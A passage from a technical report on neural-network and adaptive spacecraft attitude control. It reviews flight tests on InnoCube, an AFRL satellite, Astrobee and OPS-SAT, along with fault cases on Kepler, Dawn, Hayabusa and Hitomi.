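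Turning off the wheels can slow the satellite's spin or cause one. If a wheel caused the spin, friction slows the wheel and the satellite slows with it. But if the satellite is still and a wheel is holding momentum absorbed from outside disturbances, turning off the wheel transfers that momentum to the satellite. If that wheel loses power at 700 rpm, the satellite ends up rotating at 24° per second about z, and the monitor has already disabled the controller that could have prevented this. The coils could slow the satellite again, but the team decided that the rates in these experiments did not justify doing so automatically.

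InnoCube can safely idle because it has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. The spins that ended MAVEN and Lewis deprived them of power, so idling would not have been safe for them. The retrained network never failed, so the monitor's shutdown has not been tested on a real failure.

### The Air Force flight and its ground tests

The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July 2026 that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit, without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). This network worked at a higher level than InnoCube's. It chose target attitudes, and the satellite's attitude control system moved the wheels to reach them. A weak wheel would therefore affect the attitude control system before it affected the network.

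According to Hobbs and colleagues, the network had to point a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45° from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, including automated searches for conditions that would make the network fail. Before moving to hardware, they also ran a more detailed model of the satellite in Basilisk, the simulator that Shojaei used.

The ten processor-in-the-loop tests connected the flight processor to the Basilisk simulator, and the eight hardware-in-the-loop tests added real wheels and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests caught the error in the target attitudes and the overly frequent commands. Tests on recorded data would have missed the second problem, because it appears only when the network's commands move the simulated satellite. The team corrected the network's design between rounds of testing,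 which would have been much harder after launch.

In orbit, the network pointed the sensor as intended until the Sun came too close, and then turned it away. The simulated attitudes mostly stayed within 5° of the real ones and differed most while the satellite settled after large turns. That is close enough for a task with limits of 30° and 45°, but not for pointing a telescope.

Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, when they could start the simulations from the satellite's actual initial state. The result shows that the models described the satellite well. It does not show that they could have forecast the flight days beforehand, because nobody could have known the initial state accurately that early. The match was better than one might expect given InnoCube's trouble with its wheels. One likely reason is that the lower-level controller corrected small differences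 between the real and simulated wheels before they affected the network. Because the satellite was healthy, the comparison also does not show how well the simulator would match a damaged one.

### A warning 350 seconds ahead

The Air Force satellite also tested BetterNet, a watchdog that monitors the controlling network's activations, the intermediate values its neurons produce as it turns inputs into a command. Engineers recorded activations in simulation, along with whether the satellite met its pointing and Sun requirements, and fitted a statistical model that uses the activations to estimate the chance of meeting them. BetterNet also calculates an outlier score, which should rise when the activations differ from those recorded in simulation.

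During the flight, predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so a backup controller would have had nearly six minutes to take over. The outlier score stayed low because the situation resembled the simulated ones.

But a backup might not have done better. If the Sun is less than 15° from the chosen direction, no attitude is both within 30° of that direction and at least 45° from the Sun. The network gave up pointing to protect the sensor, as its designers wanted. The watchdog's prediction that the task would become difficult was useful, but it did not show that the controller had become unsafe. A system that switched controllers at every such warning could replace a network that was working correctly.

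One correct warning is also little evidence of how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm or miss a failure. For an unanticipated fault, the outlier score matters more than the performance prediction, because the prediction relies on simulations that did not include the fault. Nothing on this flight was unfamiliar enough to test whether the score would rise. A weak wheel would affect the network only through the satellite's motion, and slow turns might look ordinary.

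### What shadow mode leaves out

AFRL reported that the watchdog and the guardrails, its form of runtime assurance, ran in shadow mode, where they could not act. This was cautious, since a mistaken guard can endanger a satellite that a network is steering well. A shadow-mode test can show whether a guard runs fast enough on real data and how often it would have interfered. Hobbs and colleagues left the detailed guardrail results to a later paper.

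The record becomes less informative after the first time the guard would have acted. Suppose a satellite is turning at 2° per second and the guard would have slowed it by 0.1° per second every second. An active guard would have stopped the satellite after 20 seconds, by which point it would have turned 20°. In shadow mode, the satellite turns 40° in the same time. From then on, the guard is responding to a situation that it would have prevented, and the log may count the same problem many times.

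Shadow mode cannot reveal some faults because they appear only when the guard has control. For example, an unlatched switch can alternate rapidly only if each switch changes the satellite's motion. Shadow mode also cannot reveal a backup controller that starts badly in the middle of a fast turn, or a sign error between the guard and the wheels. Engineers can look for these faults in hardware-in-the-loop tests if they let the guard act during the tests.

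Hobbs and colleagues point out that when a controller sends only target attitudes, a guard at this level can adjust the targets or switch to another controller, but it cannot change the torques directly. The guard therefore tends to intervene earlier than necessary, and shadow mode cannot measure how much of the mission would be lost to those interventions.

Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, trained a neural network to choose among three high-level actions: drifting, charging the batteries, or removing momentum from the reaction wheels. They ran it on a small satellite without letting it control the satellite. They plan to let it recommend actions for people to approve, and only later to let it act alone on types of action that operators have approved in advance. Before deployment, engineers test it on simple emergencies, such as a nearly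 empty battery with the panels facing away from the Sun. These steps can expose a bad choice before it does harm, but only if someone recognises it as bad, and after an unanticipated fault the operators may not know the right action either.

Other satellites have checked commands for safety before executing them. SatNews reported in August 2026 that a satellite had carried out 189 commands from Shield AI's Hivemind software after a separate safety program had validated them. Hivemind managed imaging, battery charge and pointing. Advanced Space, which operates the lunar spacecraft CAPSTONE, used a neural network on board to design a manoeuvre and then checked the result with another program. A check of this kind is closer to real use than shadow mode, but it must also stop bad commands and leave the spacecraft safe, which is harder than approving good ones. Neither account describes a case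 where a check did this.

### A real intervention on the space station

A guard did have to act during the earliest of the three trials, which used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. On 27 May 2025, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network control it for about seven minutes. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres, including turns, short flights and two attempts to dock.

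The first docking attempt failed. When Astrobee's position error exceeded a preset threshold, the onboard software automatically switched from the network to the robot's standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then started a second attempt with the network, which succeeded even though the robot lost contact with the ground. This is the Simplex design with a latched switch, and the flight demonstrated the switch from a failing network to a backup controller, which shadow mode cannot do because the network never controls the spacecraft.

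The intervention took place under favourable conditions, with a well-proven standard controller and an apparently undamaged robot. The researchers could not establish what went wrong, but they suspect that the station's motion caused errors in the robot's estimate of its position. If so, the backup relied on the same faulty estimate and held the robot safely only because the error was small or temporary. A damaged sensor could cause a larger or longer-lasting error, which the backup might not handle safely.

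The failure may also have a simpler explanation, since the network sometimes failed in simulation too. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes training that began with simple half-metre flights and progressed through 22 levels, with more varied targets and, later, masses up to 1.5 kg above or below the normal 9.1 kg. In simulation, the trained network came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target in 92% of runs. With a failure rate of 8%, at least one of eight manoeuvres would fail about half the time, so one failure in eight is not surprising. The comparison is rough because the simulated runs did not include docking.

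The network was also less accurate than the standard controller in simulation and in ground tests. Chapin and colleagues found that it was less accurate in orbit too, when they compared its undocking with a simulation of the standard controller, but the robot stayed within its normal tolerances. They mainly wanted to show that such a network could control a robot in orbit at all.

The tests with different masses are more relevant to unexpected changes. When the simulated mass varied by up to 9.1 kg in either direction, far beyond the trained range, the network still succeeded in 89% of runs. On the ground, it successfully moved a real Astrobee with and without an extra robotic arm attached. But in NASA's simulator, both the network and the standard controller were robust to the removal of 7 kg, which makes the robot accelerate more than four times as much for the same force. They performed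 about equally well, so this test provides no evidence that training a network gave an advantage.

### Robustness without online learning

The network on Astrobee received only the robot's current speed and distance from the target, without the recent history it would need to infer a change in mass. It succeeded because the same corrections worked for a range of masses. This robustness fails when a fault requires a different response, such as when an actuator reverses.

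InnoCube's network had slightly more information from which to detect a wheel fault. At the relaxed torque limit, one second of full torque about x should change the rotation rate by about 0.014 radians per second. The gyroscope's listed noise is a hundredth of that, so the satellite could in principle recognise a dead or reversed wheel from a single strong command. Near the target, the smallest torque changes the rate by only about 0.00035 radians per second, which is much harder to separate from noise. It is unknown whether the network uses any of this information. Its training varied inertia, sensor errors and magnetism but did not include a weak or reversed wheel, so it is unlikely to have learned how to respond to one.

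The first InnoCube test came closest to a condition outside the network's training, because the operators chose the strict torque limits after training had finished. The network steered the satellite with about 15% of the torque available in training. Such a limit reduces only large commands, so the satellite can turn more slowly and still settle normally, given enough time. A wheel that delivered only 15% of every command would be a harsher fault, because it would also weaken the small corrections near the target.

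InnoCube could fly a more direct test of adaptation. The software could halve every command to one wheel, without any signal to the controller, and restore the full commands if the monitor detected a problem. The team would need to compare the present network with one that doesn't receive the earlier readings and with a well-tuned classical controller. If only the network with earlier readings recovered fully, this would be good evidence that a network with frozen weights can adapt in orbit. Reversing the commands instead of halving them would be more informative but riskier.

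The retraining between October and December was adaptation in a broader sense, although it took place on Earth. InnoCube stores several networks and can load any of them on command, and a network takes up only about 105 kilobytes. If a satellite remains safe for weeks after a fault, the ground team could use telemetry to add the damage to the simulator, train a new network and upload it. MAVEN's team also updated its spacecraft from the ground in 2022.

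None of these flights proves that a network will behave safely. Stewart, the computer scientist who co-led the Astrobee work, told GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* that there are "no good ways to mathematically prove" that reinforcement learning algorithms work correctly. The teams leave harder forms of adaptation to future work. Chapin and colleagues list recovery from a failed thruster among possible next steps, and Djebko and colleagues hope eventually to launch networks that fine-tune themselves during their first weeks in orbit.

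## Attempts to learn while in orbit

In 2022 Airbus tried to add a continually learning neural network to the control loop of OPS-SAT, a small satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 2019 for software experiments. The project, HOPAS (Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy), stalled before the network ran in orbit. Other software has learned simpler things in orbit, such as a robot's mass or how to recognise clouds.

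### A network that corrects a classical controller

HOPAS grew out of a fault on the Solar Orbiter spacecraft. In 2020 the spacecraft suffered an unexpectedly large disturbance, which engineers later attributed to unstable friction in its reaction wheels. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan et al., 2023) reports that HOPAS handled a similar disturbance in simulation, with pointing almost ten times better than engineers had achieved by retuning the controller by hand.

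The command is the sum of two torques:

T = K(θ, ω) + N(θ, ω),

where K is a classical controller, N is the network's correction, θ is the attitude and ω is the rotation rate. The network is small, with a few thousand adjustable numbers according to ESA's *HOPAS (Hybrid online policy adaptations strategy)* (2022).

Airbus kept the classical part, K, because an untrained network's commands are essentially random. With K, the satellite can point from the start, and operators can switch off the network if it performs badly. The network's correction, N, can still be unsafe. If N were −2K, the total torque would be −K, as if the actuator were reversed. Protection therefore depends on limiting the correction or switching it off in time.

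The executive summary of ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) describes how the network learns by an evolution strategy. The software makes random variations of the control strategy, tries each one for a period called an episode, and scores how well the satellite points. After a set number of episodes, called a generation, it uses the best variations to produce the next generation.

Suppose a steady disturbance pushes the satellite with a torque of 1, and the network can adjust only a constant correction. The correction starts at 0. Each time, the software tries four corrections around the current value and moves to the average of the best two.

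| Generation | Corrections tried | Size of the torque left over | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40, −0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.90, 1.10, 1.40 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.65, −0.35, −0.15, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.85, 1.15 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90, −0.60, −0.40, −0.10 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −1.15, −0.85, −0.65, −0.35 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 | −1.00 |

The method does not need a model of the satellite, which is attractive after an unanticipated fault. But it took 16 episodes to find one number, which would be 2 hours and 40 minutes if each episode lasted ten minutes. In the first three generations, half of the trials made the pointing worse than leaving the correction unchanged.

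A classical controller with an integral term, which responds to accumulated error, would remove a steady disturbance without any of these trials. The default HOPAS baseline had no integral term, so a fair test of the network would need either a baseline that has one or a disturbance that changes too quickly for an integral term to help.

### A day of learning in four-hour pieces

Airbus expected the real network to need about a day of flight, but OPS-SAT allowed an experiment to run for at most four hours at a time. Twenty-four hours of learning would therefore take at least six sessions, and the software would save the network and return control to ESA between them.

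In simulation, Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues trained the network until it met their convergence test, which took 146 hours without breaks and 198 hours in segments, equivalent to about 50 four-hour sessions. They attribute these long times to how they set the test, and say the network can learn in less than a day.

The network helped more when the classical controller was badly tuned. It then reduced the average pointing error by 0.035° after continuous learning and 0.065° after learning in segments, compared with only 0.012° when the controller was properly tuned. While the network was learning, the error was larger and more variable.

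HOPAS is thus better suited to gradual problems such as wheel friction than to emergencies. It would be too slow for the asteroid explorer described earlier, which had two hours of battery power. The disturbances on OPS-SAT might have been too small to show the benefit, so the team added an option to create a larger one by sending extra commands to the wheels. That would have been a good test, since engineers could have compared the network's correction with a disturbance they knew exactly.

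Airbus had developed safety checks specific to HOPAS but relied on ordinary fault protection for OPS-SAT. Its engineers reasoned that operators could easily switch off the experiment and that the special checks had never triggered in simulation. Being able to switch off the experiment is a sensible safeguard on an experimental satellite. The simulation results are weaker support, because the simulator might have left out the condition that would trigger the checks.

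### Where the flight tests stopped

OPS-SAT's experimental computer was separate from the unit that ran its sensors and wheels. That unit had its own controller but no way to add a correction to the controller's torque, so Airbus had to write a replacement for the classical controller too. It planned to test the system in stages.

| Stage | Purpose | Outcome in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Check the link to the attitude unit | Ran, with long delays |
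| Send preset wheel commands | Check that the satellite turns as expected | Ran, but inconclusive |
| Run the classical controller | Measure pointing without the network | Not achieved by the 2023 paper |
| Run the full software | Check that it can save and reload the network | Not achieved by the 2023 paper |
| Learn over many sessions | Improve on the classical controller | Dropped from the project |

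The software needed new measurements every 500 milliseconds. In a three-hour test, 72% of requests met that target, but 17% took more than two seconds and the longest took 13.35 seconds. The link then failed throughout the last hour. The team moved the requests into a separate process so that a slow request would not stop the controller, but this could not make the measurements arrive sooner.

The commanding test in November 2022 was supposed to turn the satellite about each axis in succession. Data were missing for one turn, and the satellite's rotation rate drifted when the wheels had no command to change speed. In the clearest turn, the satellite appeared to rotate the wrong way, according to ESA's final presentation on the project. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues later found and corrected a sign error in their software. Because the test used no feedback, it exposed the error before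 any controller depended on the sign.

Problems with OPS-SAT itself took up much of the time. A corrupted file system delayed the first orbital tests from June to September, ground station trouble followed in November, and further file corruption stopped the tests in December. The learning algorithm had not run in orbit by 7 December 2022, according to the executive summary of that date.

The 2023 conference paper reports one later flight test of a commanding version of the software, on 7 April 2023. It still lists closed-loop control and running the AI in orbit as "yet to be achieved". Mission Control, a company that ran its own experiment on OPS-SAT, reports that the satellite completed its final orbit on 22 May 2024. A test between those dates would have been possible, but Djebko and colleagues still described HOPAS in late 2025 as an attempted demonstration.

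Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues concluded that they should have tested the link before refining the learning algorithm in simulation, as the OPS-SAT team had recommended. The project therefore provides flight evidence about the timing and wiring that any learning controller would depend on, but little about whether the learning method would work in orbit.

### How old data can harm control and learning

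When a new measurement was late, the HOPAS software reused the last one. This was particularly risky because OPS-SAT initially accepted only wheel speeds, not torques, so the software had to add up its torque commands over time to calculate the speed to command.

For example, suppose a satellite is at rest, 1° from its target, and the controller demands an angular acceleration of

θ̈ = −0.25θ − θ̇,

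in degrees and seconds. With prompt measurements, the satellite returns to the target without overshooting. Now suppose the link freezes for ten seconds. Every half second the software sees the same 1° error and asks for another 0.125° per second of rotation, but none of these commands reaches the wheels. When the link recovers, the software asks for all 2.5° per second at once. The satellite swings about 1.1° past the target, further than its original error.

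In the team's simulation, such gaps caused errors of more than 2°. The engineers changed the software to treat the torque as zero whenever it had no new measurement, which made the swings much smaller. The satellite is still uncontrolled during the gap, so this works only if it can safely coast for that long.

Old data also distort the scores from which the network learns. Suppose each measurement earns a reward equal to minus the pointing error, and a missing measurement earns zero. Variation A averages an error of 0.2° over 100 measurements and scores −20. Variation B averages 0.3° over 60 measurements, with another 40 missing, so it scores −18 and appears better. Airbus divided each score by the number of valid measurements, which gives −0.2 for A and −0.3 for B and correctly ranks A higher.

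This does not recover what happened while the link was frozen. A variation could turn the satellite away from the target during a gap, and the next variation would start from that bad attitude and appear to have caused it. The network also had an internal memory that kept changing during gaps, so the team could not predict what behaviour the network would learn. According to ESA's executive summary, these delays could severely compromise the learning.

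### Estimating mass by moving

A simpler kind of learning has run on Astrobee, the space station robot. *The RATTLE Motion Planning Algorithm for Robust Online Parametric Model Improvement* (Albee, Ekal and colleagues, 2022) describes software that estimates the robot's mass and its moments of inertia about three axes, which change when it picks up cargo.

RATTLE first plans a route around obstacles. Every 12 seconds it then plans the next part of the motion by minimising

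tracking error + control effort + Σ γᵢ(F⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the planned motion would reveal about the four unknowns. The diagonal entries of its inverse give the smallest variances the estimates could have. In this practical form of dual control, the weights γᵢ set how much extra movement the software adds to estimate each unknown. The software reduces a weight as the estimate improves and sets it to zero once the estimate is precise enough.

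The mass shows why larger movements help. If the robot applies a known force f and measures its acceleration n times, with random error σ each time, the relative uncertainty in its mass m is

σm/(f√n).

Astrobee has a mass of 9.58 kg. With a force of 0.2 newtons and an error of 0.01 m/s² in each acceleration measurement, the software needs about 92 measurements to reach 5% error, which takes 18 seconds at five measurements per second. With half the force, it needs 73 seconds.

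The robot has to move to its destination anyway, so it can learn its mass with little extra motion. Learning its moments of inertia requires rotations that it might not otherwise make. Albee and colleagues compared two runs in orbit, one with the information term and one without. The mass estimates were similar, but the inertia estimates were better with the extra rotation.

A separate controller allowed for the remaining uncertainty by keeping some thrust in reserve to push the robot back towards its planned path. It has a theoretical guarantee that the robot stays within a tube around that path if disturbances stay within assumed limits. In simulation, better mass estimates let the software narrow the tube. The guarantee covered the robot's position, while an ordinary fixed-gain controller handled its attitude.

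### How accurate the learning was

*The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023) gives the most detailed results. After 40 seconds of learning in a three-minute demonstration, RATTLE's estimates were wrong by 0.4% for mass and by 0.9%, 1.4% and 6.9% for the three moments of inertia. The robot had not picked up an object. The researchers mimicked a pickup by starting the software with uncertain estimates, while the true values stayed the same.

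The researchers obtained these estimates on the ground by replaying the flight data through an improved algorithm, so the errors do not show how accurate the robot's estimates were during flight. Albee and colleagues also replayed their data, because they had tuned the onboard estimator poorly. The flights are good evidence that the planner, estimator and controller can run together on a small robot in orbit, but not that the robot learned an accurate model in time to use it.

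Another weakness of the mass result is that it relies on a correction fitted using the known mass. The robot accelerated more than its commanded forces and known mass implied, for reasons the researchers had not established. They corrected for this by fitting a scale factor for each axis to data from all the RATTLE flights, so an estimate based on those factors should come out close to the known mass. A spacecraft could calibrate itself this way before a fault, but the correction would have to remain valid afterwards.

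The improved algorithm also assumes that mass and inertia stay constant, and it gives old measurements as much influence as equally informative new ones. If the mass changed after 200 measurements, the estimate would need about 200 similar new ones to move halfway to the new mass. The algorithm rejects measurements that differ too much from its predictions. This filters out errors in the robot's estimated position, but it could also filter out evidence of a sudden real fault.

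The exploratory movements also made Astrobee's position estimates less reliable. Astrobee finds its position partly by recognising features in camera images. Fast rotation blurred the images, and the estimated position sometimes jumped. RATTLE's calculation favoured rotation for the information it should provide, but did not account for how rotation degraded the measurements.

Computing time was also limited. Astrobee's software ran about half as fast in orbit as on the ground, partly because its navigation system had a larger map to search. The controller took 0.16 of the available 0.2 seconds on average and sometimes exceeded the limit. RATTLE also had to put delayed measurements and commands back in chronological order. *Online Information-Aware Motion Planning with Inertial Parameter Learning for Robotic Free-Flyers* (2021) describes an earlier simulation by RATTLE's developers in which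 the planner and controller received new estimates only every 16 seconds, so that a rapidly changing model would not make the controller unstable.

The consequences of a mistake in the Astrobee tests were mild. At its default speed limit of 0.1 m/s, Astrobee has about 0.05 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as an apple dropped from 5 cm. An astronaut watched the tests, and operators could stop them. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (Albee, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) describes collisions inside the station as expected and non-fatal, which is not true of collisions between a spacecraft and the outside of a station.

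### Models trained outside the control loop

OPS-SAT did train models in orbit, but for a different purpose. *OPS-SAT OrbitAI*, by Labrèche, describes how the satellite learned to recognise conditions in which sunlight could damage its camera lens. The best reported model had a balanced accuracy of 89%, which is the average of its success rates on dangerous and safe conditions. If it did equally well on both, it would miss about one dangerous exposure in nine. Such a model would be poor as the only protection for an expensive telescope, but the experiment was a useful trial of onboard training.

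Other satellites have learned to classify images. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* reports that researchers trained a cloud detector in flight on a D-Orbit spacecraft. More recently, Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, retrained the last layer of a cloud detector in orbit using pictures the satellite had taken itself.

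Sending the pictures to Earth would have taken too much of SpIRIT's limited radio capacity, so the ground team labelled each one as cloudy or not using weather data for its time and place, and looked at a small preview when the weather was patchy. The team then selected the ten pictures where the network's output differed most from the weather data and sent their labels to the satellite. The software trained on those ten pictures five times, changing only the network's last layer.

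The researchers compared the old and new networks on 20 other pictures. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network gives a cloudy picture a higher cloud score than a clear one, rose by 0.51. Since this measure cannot exceed 1, the original network must have scored at most about 0.49 on these pictures, no better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

That is a large improvement, but only three of the 20 pictures were clear, and 16 of the labels came from weather data alone. The F1 score, which combines missed clouds and false alarms, also rose by 0.87, but a network that called every picture cloudy would score 0.92. The team had planned more tests, but the satellite developed faults and reached the end of its life. Nothing in the published account links those faults to the retraining.

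### What a mistake could damage

None of these projects changed a neural network's weights in orbit while the network was controlling a spacecraft, though a less publicised mission may have. RATTLE changed a physical model inside the control loop, and the 2026 SpIRIT trial changed a network that was outside it. HOPAS would have changed a network inside the loop. InnoCube's network flew with its weights frozen.

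| Project | What it was meant to learn | Did it learn in orbit? | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATTLE | Mass and moments of inertia | Yes, but the accurate estimates came later | A wrong movement or a slow collision |
| OrbitAI | When sunlight threatens the camera | Yes | An exposed lens or a needless shutdown |
| SpIRIT | Which pictures contain clouds | Yes | Wrongly sorted pictures |
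| HOPAS | A correction to the control torque | No recorded run | Lost pointing, which could affect power and communication |

A physical parameter is the easiest of these to check. Mass cannot be negative, and burning fuel cannot increase it, so software can reject an impossible estimate before the controller uses it. Engineers have no such rule for the thousands of weights in the HOPAS network. They can limit the torque the network adds, but must judge the weights mainly by how the satellite moves.

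Mistakes also differ in how easily operators can reverse them. If an update makes a cloud detector worse, they can restore the old weights and process the stored pictures again. Restoring a controller's old weights would stop it from repeating a bad command, but would not undo that command's effects on the satellite's spin or battery charge.

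## Mission cases: unexpected failures and changed controllers

The faults that have tested spacecraft control most severely all occurred on spacecraft with conventional controllers. After hardware failed on Kepler, Dawn and Hayabusa, engineers on Earth worked out new ways to steer them. On Hitomi and STEREO-B, software reacted to rotation that did not exist, and both spacecraft were lost. SLIM lost an engine 50 metres above the Moon, which left no time for anyone on Earth to help.

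### Kepler's balance on sunlight

NASA's Kepler telescope launched in 2009 with four reaction wheels and needed three to point accurately. One failed in July 2012 and a second in May 2013. Two wheels can control only two axes, and Charles Sobeck of the Kepler team explained that the thrusters were not designed for accurate pointing.

Kepler's second wheel failure was outside its original design, but engineers were already thinking about the problem when it happened. In April 2013, a month before the failure, NASA held a workshop on steering spacecraft with a mixture of wheels and other actuators. NASA says the workshop produced 16 findings and nine recommendations. According to a NASA paper on two-wheel control, it studied three spacecraft in detail, including Kepler, Dawn and Mars Odyssey.

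Engineers at Ball Aerospace, which had built Kepler, proposed using the pressure of sunlight to help steady the spacecraft. Kepler is symmetrical, so in the right attitude sunlight pushes almost equally on both sides of the axis that the wheels can't control. According to JPL, the wheels counter the push about the other two axes, and the thrusters correct the remaining imbalance about the third.

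The balance has to be very good. If sunlight pushes with a force F along a line that misses the centre of mass by a distance d, a spacecraft that starts at rest turns through an angle of

Fdt²/(2J)

in a time t, where J is its moment of inertia. With a force of 50 micronewtons and an inertia of 1,000 kg m², values chosen for illustration, a 10 cm miss turns the spacecraft by 67° in six hours. A 1 mm miss turns it by 0.67°. A model made on the ground is unlikely to be accurate to a millimetre, so the team had to find the balance by moving the real telescope. Sobeck described mapping it from 70 million kilometres away, with limited communications and a reduced staff.

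This experiment used the only vehicle available, but it was fairly safe because errors built up over hours and the thrusters could still correct them. The team had also checked the idea on paper. NASA specialists analysed this kind of control independently of Ball, and NASA reports that the two sets of results agreed well.

JPL's *NASA's K2 Mission* describes the Ball engineers waiting in late August 2013 to learn whether the method had worked. NASA's *Kepler's Second Light* (2013) reports that spacecraft tests were still under way on 26 November. SpaceNews says the team resumed science within months, and regular observing campaigns began in mid-2014, about a year after the failure.

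The new controller also required a new mission, called K2. Kepler had observed one patch of sky for four years, but now it had to point within the plane of its orbit and change targets about every three months. An onboard adaptive law could not have made this change, because that would have meant abandoning the target it was designed to track.

### Dawn's spare methods

Dawn, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the asteroid Vesta and then the dwarf planet Ceres, had four reaction wheels and twelve small hydrazine thrusters. According to JPL's *Engineers Assess Dawn's Reaction Wheel* (2010), the spacecraft detected too much friction in one wheel on 17 June 2010 and switched it off. In August 2012, as Dawn was leaving Vesta, onboard software powered off a second wheel, according to SatNews' *JPL… Wheely Worrisome (Satellite)* (2012). In both cases, the automatic response only switched off the faulty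 wheel, and people decided how to fly without it.

Dawn's engineers had two ways to control the spacecraft's orientation. Thrusters alone could control all three axes, but they used irreplaceable hydrazine. A hybrid mode used the two remaining wheels for two axes and thrusters for the third, which saved hydrazine but wore out the wheels. The engineers kept both options. *Dawn's Mission At Ceres* (2016) reports that Dawn flew every transfer between orbits at Ceres without its wheels, which saved the wheels for observations.

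The team tested the hybrid mode long before Dawn reached Ceres in 2015. The Space Collective's *Dawn Space Probe* describes a 27-hour series of exercises in November 2013, although it gets other details of the mission wrong, including the type of thruster. If the test had gone badly, the engineers could have returned to thrusters alone and would have had more than a year to find the cause.

This preparation helped when a third wheel failed on 23 April 2017. Boucher (2017) reports in *Dawn Spacecraft 3rd Reaction Wheel Malfunctions* that the team discovered the failure at a scheduled contact the next day, diagnosed it, and had Dawn back in its standard configuration on 25 April, using hydrazine for control. Dawn recovered in two days, compared with about a year for Kepler, largely because Dawn already carried a tested alternative.

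### Hayabusa's xenon jets

Japan's Hayabusa probe lost two of its three reaction wheels in 2005, before landing on the asteroid Itokawa that November. A fuel leak then disabled its chemical thrusters, and the probe began to turn its antenna away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun.

Hayabusa still had xenon, the propellant for its ion engines. In early December the engineers decided to release it unburned through the engines' neutralisers, small devices that normally keep the exhaust from charging the spacecraft. The neutralisers sat away from the centre of mass, so the escaping gas could turn the probe. The engineers wrote the software in about a day. They first used the gas jets to change the spin rate, which confirmed that the method worked, and then to turn the spin axis back towards the Sun and Earth.

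One day left the team little time for simulation, but waiting was also dangerous. Another gas release set Hayabusa wobbling on 8 December, and the team lost contact until January 2006. The probe returned to Earth in June 2010. Of these cases, Hayabusa's rescue best supports trying an almost untested controller, because the team would probably have lost the probe otherwise.

### Hitomi's wrong signs

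Two separate faults, four weeks apart, destroyed the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi in 2016. The first was an unchecked update to its thruster settings. Operators sent the new settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom carrying some of its instruments, which changed its moments of inertia. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) explains that the operations plan written before launch did not include this update.

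An operator at a support company copied new thruster settings by hand from one software tool into another. The first tool gave some as negative values, but the second required positive ones. The operator had not done this task before and had no manual, and left the minus signs in. The operator asked a colleague for the simulator run that should have come next, but did not explain that it had to check the new settings, so nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing the missed check.

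In JAXA's simplified example of the effect of the signs, thrusters 2 and 4 should each fire for 100 units to apply a negative torque about the z axis.

| Step | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct firing times | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| With the wrong signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After the fuel-saving step | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The fuel-saving step subtracts the smallest firing time from the firing times of all four thrusters. With correct settings, this removes wasted thrust. Here, when the controller requested negative torque, the step turned off the correct pair of thrusters and fired the opposite pair. Requests for positive torque still worked, so the thrusters could produce only positive torque, whatever the controller requested.

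An adaptive law could not have corrected this fault by reversing its commands, as it could with an ordinary reversed actuator. It would have requested positive torque and received it, so the satellite would have kept accelerating. To stop it, software would have had to bypass the settings and command the thrusters individually. Simulating a turn in each direction before the upload would have exposed the error, and JAXA later reproduced the acceleration in simulation.

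The first fault had no effect for 27 days because the wheels were steering the spacecraft. The second fault came on 26 March, after a planned turn. Hitomi's star tracker restarted once the Earth was out of its view, and the estimator assigned a large error to the gyroscopes, as it had after earlier turns. Tracker data normally corrected this value quickly, but this time the tracker dropped out almost at once and the value stayed at 21.7° per hour.

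The tracker recovered about four minutes later, but the software ignored any tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1°. The designers had added this rule to keep out occasional bad readings. Because the error was growing at 21.7° per hour, it reached 1° in 2 minutes and 46 seconds, so the software rejected the tracker's correct readings when it recovered.

The controller used the wheels to cancel a rotation that did not exist, which slowly turned the satellite away from the Sun. A Sun sensor could have revealed this, but the designers had left it out of the fault check to avoid needless interruptions, because its accurate range was 20° and normal observations required 30°. The magnetic coils that normally removed momentum from the wheels also relied on the incorrect attitude estimate. By the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, close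 to their limit of 120.

When they reached the limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters, and the wrong settings mattered for the first time. The satellite spun faster until its solar panels and the boom broke off, which JAXA estimates happened at roughly 90° to 150° per second.

About six and a half hours passed between the first false estimate and the break-up, which left time to intervene. Stations in Spain and Australia received telemetry during three passes in that time, all showing the wrong attitude. JAXA found that ground staff made no special response. The engineers had decided during design that people would watch for rejected tracker data, but nobody had properly passed this on to the operators, and no alarm prompted them to act.

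### STEREO-B's failed gyroscope

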